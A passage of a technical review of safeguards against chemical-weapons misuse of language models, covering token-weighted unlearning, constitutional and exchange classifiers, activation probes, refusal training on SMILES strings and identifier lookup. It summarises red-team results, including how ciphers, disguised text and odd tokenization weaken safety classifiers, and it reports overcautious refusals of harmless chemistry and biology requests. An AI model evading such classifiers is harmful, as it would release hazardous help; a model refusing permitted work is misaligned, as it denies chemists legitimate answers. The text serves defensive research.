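Most tokens in a forget text carry no sensitive information. Lowering the probability of "the" damages the model's English without removing any knowledge. Three methods from 2026 therefore weight each token's term in the loss to concentrate unlearning on the tokens that carry the facts. They differ in how they find those tokens.

Koh and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Function words tend to be easy to predict, while names and facts often have many plausible alternatives. If *H*ᵢ is the entropy at token *i* of a text with *n* tokens, its weight is

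$$\omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}.$$

When a name splits into pieces, this weighting can fall mostly on the first one. In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, the answer mentions a waiter and an optometrist, and the highest weights fall on "Wait" and "Opt", the hard-to-predict first pieces of the two words. If the pieces of "ampicillin" ("amp", "ic" and "illin") had entropies of 3.0, 0.8 and 0.2, their weights, calculated over the name alone, would be 2.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The method would then mainly train the model not to start the name. That may be enough to stop the model from writing the name in its usual form, but another identifier for the drug would begin with a different token.

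Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, scores each token by combining entropy with a test of what the prediction depends on. The test hides the nouns in the question and measures how much the probability of each answer token changes. A token that becomes much less predictable probably depends on the hidden nouns. By default, the method unlearns only the 20% of tokens with the highest combined scores. On WMDP, whose forget set has no questions, it hides noun phrases in the passages instead.

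Yüce and colleagues' method, ATWU, learns token weights during unlearning. A small function scores each token from the model's activations. Training gives a token a high weight if the model can stop predicting it without getting worse on the retain set. The method needs neither labels nor a list of nouns.

| Method | Sign that a token matters | Tests | Main limits stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
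| Koh and colleagues | High entropy | TOFU, WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Designed for gradient ascent; may behave differently in other types of model |
| Wu and Zhou | Depends on hidden nouns, or high entropy | TOFU, WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Can miss facts expressed without nouns; settings may need retuning; no test against attempts to recover the knowledge |
| Yüce and colleagues | Little conflict with the retain set | TOFU, and questions about real public figures | Weaker with small forget sets; single runs; depends on a model as judge |

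Token selection brings modest gains on hazardous subjects. When Wu and Zhou added it to four existing methods on two models, accuracy on WMDP biology fell by a further 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The main benefit was that the models retained more general knowledge, scoring 0.6 to 4.8 points higher than without selection. Koh and colleagues compared methods at settings that all left general knowledge at roughly 35%, down from 45% in the original model. Entropy weighting lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 36.5%, compared with 39.8% for plain gradient ascent, but simply selecting named entities worked as well as entropy weighting.

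Yüce and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing the right tokens is not the main difficulty. On a small Llama model, correct labels for which tokens carried the facts scored only 39.5 on their overall measure with plain gradient ascent, but 86.2 with a loss whose gradient shrinks as a token becomes improbable, as NPO's does. Their learned weights scored 78.1 with a version of that second loss. With plain gradient ascent, the learned weights scored 27.2, below the 39.4 for entropy weights. Much of ATWU's advantage over the entropy method therefore comes from the loss function.

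Further training often restores unlearned knowledge, usually more easily than it teaches knowledge that data filtering kept out. Wu and Zhou warn that unlearning only a few tokens may leave traces of the knowledge, which further training or adversarial probing could recover.

It is also unclear how any of these weights would behave on chemical notation. Software that finds nouns is designed for prose and could label a SMILES string almost arbitrarily. Entropy is concentrated at the start of a drug name but may be spread over many atoms in a SMILES string. ATWU's scoring function avoids both assumptions, but hazardous and harmless compounds share most of their SMILES tokens, so suppressing almost any shared token would conflict with a retain set that contains ordinary chemistry.

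## Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier on requests and answers tries to detect dangerous exchanges as they happen. It leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, so unlike unlearning, it does not have to reach every form in which the model has stored a fact. The developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, and can also supplement it with other tools, such as a lookup in a database of compounds. These classifiers often have less text to work with than a document filter, because a request may be only one line long.

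### From written rules to a score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They built it in five steps.

1. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-English list of content to block and content to allow. The chemical-weapons version blocks help with obtaining, making or using the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. It allows subjects such as common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry.
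2. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further processing varies the form of these examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them.
4. The developers train one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers. They add a pool of ordinary harmless text to the training data.
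5. They set a threshold for each classifier's score, aiming to block as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

Adding training examples generated from the list of allowed content improved robustness by more than 40% at a given rate of false alarms, probably because the examples helped the classifiers learn the boundary between allowed and prohibited content.

The third step matters most for chemical names, because a classifier trained on several identifiers for a compound is more likely to recognise the compound under each of them. Sharma and colleagues mention translation and paraphrase, but not replacing a compound's name with its SMILES string. They left out some details for security reasons, so they may have done this too.

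The answer classifier produces a score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once a score passes the threshold. Later in training, the classifier learns to use the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t}\, \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where *z*_τ is the raw score at token τ and σ converts it to a probability. One high score is enough to stop an answer, so a string that splits into more tokens has more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless string had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold. A one-token name would stop the answer 0.1% of the time, and a string of 28 tokens, the median for SMILES in Raja and colleagues' test, would stop it 2.8% of the time. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated in practice, so the real difference is probably smaller.

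### Testing the chemical-weapons version

An early prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past it. None found a method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

The chemical-weapons version was a more practical design. Sharma and colleagues trained its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran automated tests on many disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. They first discarded any version that did not get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, because blocking an attack that already fails is not evidence that the classifiers work. The main test used 5,681 attempts built with techniques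 that were not in the classifiers' training data.

The model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results show that a classifier can handle many unfamiliar rewordings of a request. They are weak evidence about identifiers, because the test covered only ten questions and Sharma and colleagues do not break down the results by how each question identified a compound. In a separate experiment, larger classifiers were more robust and, when judging requests, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. This adds to the earlier concern about using a small classifier to guard a model that reads chemistry much better.

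### Reading the answer together with the request

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It first processes the request, then processes the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, with the request still in context.

Reading the request and the answer together could help a classifier handle chemical notation. Suppose a classifier has to detect questions about painkiller doses, and a user gives aspirin's SMILES string and asks how much an adult should take. The model replies in plain English that aspirin is usually taken every few hours, up to a daily limit. A classifier that reads SMILES poorly can tell from the request that the user wants a dose, but not which drug it is for. The answer names the drug, but without the request it could pass for general information. With both, the classifier can tell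 that the user is asking for a dose of aspirin.

Part of this benefit comes from reading the answer, which the 2025 system also did. The exchange classifier adds the most when neither the request nor the answer is clear alone, but one of them must still identify the subject in a form the classifier can recognize.

The final system also uses a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. A probe works on the same tokens as the model it guards, while a document filter or separate classifier may have its own tokenizer. If the guarded model recognises a SMILES string as aspirin, that recognition may be present in its activations, where a probe could detect it. A separate small classifier would have to recognise the string by itself. No one has published a test of whether probes have this advantage on chemical notation.

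During training, the probe's raw scores are averaged over a sliding window:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

Averaging scores over a window of tokens prevents a single odd token from triggering a false alarm, which is a risk with the running maximum. Long strings still count for more than short ones, as in a simple average, and a 28-token SMILES string can fill the whole window. In use, the classifier replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

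The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe and the classifier together were more robust than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. As with a two-stage document filter, the second stage can't catch anything the first stage lets through.

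The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of eight target questions, it obtained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
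| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system, so its vulnerability rate is very uncertain. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence for reading the request and answer together. Across all three, testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate, although the models and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

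Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they introduced the new architecture. The reduction in compute is clearer. If the older safeguard added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the newest one would add less than 1%.

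### What ciphers can show about chemical names

Published tests have found that ciphers and unusual ways of splitting text into tokens can both weaken safety behaviour. There is only weak evidence that an awkwardly split chemical name would have the same effect.

A cipher changes the characters, so a classifier has to decode the text before judging it, and it may never have seen similar text in training. The chemical name "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid", by contrast, is standard notation that appears in papers, databases and textbooks. A model may find it hard to read, but the tokenizer splits it in the usual way, and the model has had some opportunity to learn what those tokens mean. Forcing an unusual split on familiar text is a closer comparison to chemical names because it keeps the characters, but it creates unfamiliar input that an ordinary request about a compound doesn't contain.

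Disguised text can also make the guarded model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Ordinary chemical notation doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Models in ChemIDBench answered structural questions better from SMILES than from trivial names.

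Ciphers and chemical notation also call for different defences. Few people have an innocent reason to write to a chatbot in cipher, so Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block coded communication whatever its content. They also instructed it to flag any dialogue that was completely unintelligible. Chemists use SMILES every day, so applying such a rule to chemical notation would block a great deal of legitimate work. Even the rule against coded communication could cause false alarms if a small classifier mistook an unfamiliar SMILES string for coded text. Sharma and colleagues do not report testing for this.

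### Refusal training with names and SMILES

With refusal training, the guarded model itself decides whether to answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this method on compounds written as names and as SMILES. They listed 633 illicit and 633 legitimate compounds and used PubChem to find a SMILES string for each. The training data paired each synthesis request with a preferred and a rejected answer. For illicit compounds, the preferred answer was a refusal.

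They trained Llama 2 on each form separately and tested it on reworded requests. An automatic judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain warning words or did not describe a way to make the compound.

| Model | Names: illicit requests refused | Names: legitimate requests answered | SMILES: illicit requests refused | SMILES: legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 94.6% | 48.6% | 80.0% | 20.9% |
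| After training | 96.1% | 63.7% | 91.4% | 34.4% |

After training, the model refused requests about illicit compounds nearly as often when they used SMILES as when they used names. But it answered only about a third of legitimate users' requests that used SMILES, compared with almost two thirds of those that used names.

The gap between a model's refusal rates for illicit and legitimate requests shows how well it distinguishes them. Before training, Llama 2 refused 80.0% of illicit requests and 79.1% of legitimate ones when they used SMILES, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with the compound. Training widened the gap to 26 percentage points with SMILES, and from 43 points to 60 with names. All six existing models in the study distinguished illicit from legitimate requests less well with SMILES than with names.

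These figures need some care because the test used the same compounds as the training data, and the model could have memorised which strings to refuse. The judge also counted an answer as a refusal if the model failed to understand a SMILES string and gave no method, which would raise the score on illicit compounds and lower it on legitimate ones. It counted a warning that a legitimate compound is toxic as a refusal too.

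The study also doesn't show whether training on names carries over to SMILES, because Zhang and colleagues kept the two forms separate. Developers would benefit most from knowing this, because they can't include every identifier in the training data. A test of this transfer should also use new compounds.

In a further experiment with names, a model trained only on illicit requests refused most legitimate ones. Training on about one legitimate example for every two illicit ones gave the best overall results.

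In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended refusal training to models that accept both text and a molecular graph, a direct description of a molecule's atoms and bonds. The graph reaches the model through a separate encoder, so the text tokenizer doesn't split it. Before this training, supplying the graph made one model answer harmful requests more often and another less often.

Their method trains the model on both kinds of input and adds a penalty for differences between them:

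$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} = K_{GG} + K_{TT} - 2K_{GT}.$$

Each *K* is the average similarity between the model's representations of two graphs, two texts, or a graph and a text. The penalty is smallest when graphs and texts have the same overall distribution. The penalty doesn't require the graph of aspirin to match text about aspirin, so it doesn't directly address the binding failures that Saadi and Wang found.

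After this training, the first model attempted to answer none of the harmful requests from text alone and 2% with a graph. It wrongly refused 1% of permitted requests about hazardous molecules, which suggests that its refusals depended on the purpose of a request as well as the molecule. But its refusals of ordinary chemistry tasks rose from zero to 16% from text alone and 11% with a graph. In the second model, they rose from 1% or less to 38% and 35%, respectively.

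Current models also respond differently to different identifiers. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make 282 compounds, ranging from harmless to banned. They identified each compound by its common name, SMILES string, InChI string and CAS number, a registry number that carries no structural information.

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 refused between 81% and 90% of requests for controlled compounds, depending on the form of the identifier, and Claude Fable 5 refused between 90% and 97%. No single form produced the most refusals for every model and type of compound. If splitting a name into more tokens simply weakened safety behaviour, the pattern would probably be more regular. However, the study measured whole systems, including any provider's filters, and changing the identifier changed more than the tokenization, as it did in ChemIDBench. The study's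 refusal rates also leave out answers in which the model failed to identify the compound.

### Resolving identifiers before checking them

A developer can avoid much of this problem by converting each compound's identifiers to a single database entry before making a decision. ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant that gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, did this. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that runs automatically whenever a user asks how to make a compound.

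1. A tool accepts a common name, an IUPAC name or a SMILES string and finds the compound's CAS number in PubChem.
2. Another tool compares that number with international lists of chemical weapons and the materials used to make them.
3. If the number is on a list, ChemCrow stops and warns the user. Otherwise it continues, adding safety information about the compound.

ChemCrow separately checks whether PubChem classifies the compound as explosive. It follows the same process for harmless and hazardous compounds. In one example, a user asked how to make the painkiller paracetamol. ChemCrow found that paracetamol was not a controlled chemical and provided a procedure with general laboratory safety advice. In another, the compound was on a control list, and ChemCrow stopped.

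Once the tool has found the right entry, tokenization no longer affects the comparison, because the software matches registry numbers character by character. "Aspirin", "acetylsalicylic acid" and either of the SMILES strings given earlier should all lead to the same entry. Tokenization still matters one step earlier, when the language model copies the identifier into the tool. Bran and colleagues warn that even a good tool is useless if the model gives it bad input. Databases and dedicated programs should do the conversion, since *ChemInsight* showed that language models often get it wrong.

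Even if a lookup finds every compound, a list of known hazards can't settle whether an unlisted one is dangerous. Language models don't reliably settle this either. In *onepot-Bench 0*, some models that separated harmless compounds from established controlled ones did much worse on less familiar related compounds, which suggests that they were partly recognising known molecules instead of judging the risk.

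The identity of a compound also doesn't show the purpose of a request. Someone may ask about a controlled chemical to treat a patient, write a history or clean up a spill, while a dangerous request may mention only common materials. ChemCrow's rule of stopping at a listed compound is reasonable for a program that plans laboratory work. A general chatbot would do better to treat the lookup as evidence. It could add the compound's legal status and everyday name to the classifier's input and let the classifier judge the whole exchange. Everyday names helped the models that Saadi and Wang tested.

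Bran and colleagues give no error rate for their check. A useful evaluation would count the controlled compounds the check missed, the harmless compounds it wrongly stopped, and the identifiers it could not resolve.

### False alarms for chemists

An average over all users hides most of the burden classifiers place on chemists. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless text.

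| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| Users' questions about chemistry | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

Users' chemistry questions were about nine times as likely to be blocked as ordinary conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, a chemist who asked 20 unrelated questions in a day would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. For questions as specialised as those in GPQA, the chance would reach 78% after five questions.

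Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. In support of this, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness. Specialised questions also tend to contain more systematic names, so difficulty processing these names could contribute, but the experiment did not separate this from difficulty with the subject. Newer probes may not solve the problem, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than external classifiers did.

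False alarms remained common in 2026. In *onepot-Bench 0*, requests about 50 harmless compounds led to refusals from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in 96% of cases and from Fable 5 in 39%, at high reasoning effort and averaged over the four forms of identifier. GPT-5.5 refused 7%. To compare models fairly, the benchmark combines the share of harmless requests answered, *c*, with the share of controlled ones refused, *q*:

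$$A = \sqrt{c\,q}.$$

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores zero. With SMILES alone, GPT-5.5 scored about 85%, Fable 5 about 84% and Muse Spark about 23%.

In the same benchmark, models had to calculate routine properties, such as molecular weight or the number of rings, from SMILES strings. Fable 5 refused 38 of the 800 questions at low reasoning effort and 75 at high effort. Most refusals concerned biologics, which are large molecules such as peptides. GPT-5.5 and several other models read the same strings well without this problem, so refusals are avoidable even with unusual notation.

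*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models refused legitimate biology research requests more often than constructed threats when the requests were put to them directly. In most configurations, the providers' filters caused more of these refusals than the models did. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of routine diagnoses and medical exam questions, but could not establish whether Anthropic's classifier was responsible. Both studies suggest that filters or models respond more to a request's subject than to its purpose, but neither isolates the effect of names.

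When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. The *onepot-Bench 0* figures may therefore overstate the current problem, especially for biologics. A later Anthropic system card reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but that finding concerns classifiers for cyberattacks, not chemistry.

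In these cases Fable 5 switches to a less capable model, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the model refused. When *onepot-Bench 0* sent the questions Fable 5 refused to Claude Opus 5, average accuracy at high effort rose from 87.5% to 96.4%, the best result in the test. Those questions were simple enough for the weaker model, but a false alarm hurts a chemist more when only the stronger model can answer the question.
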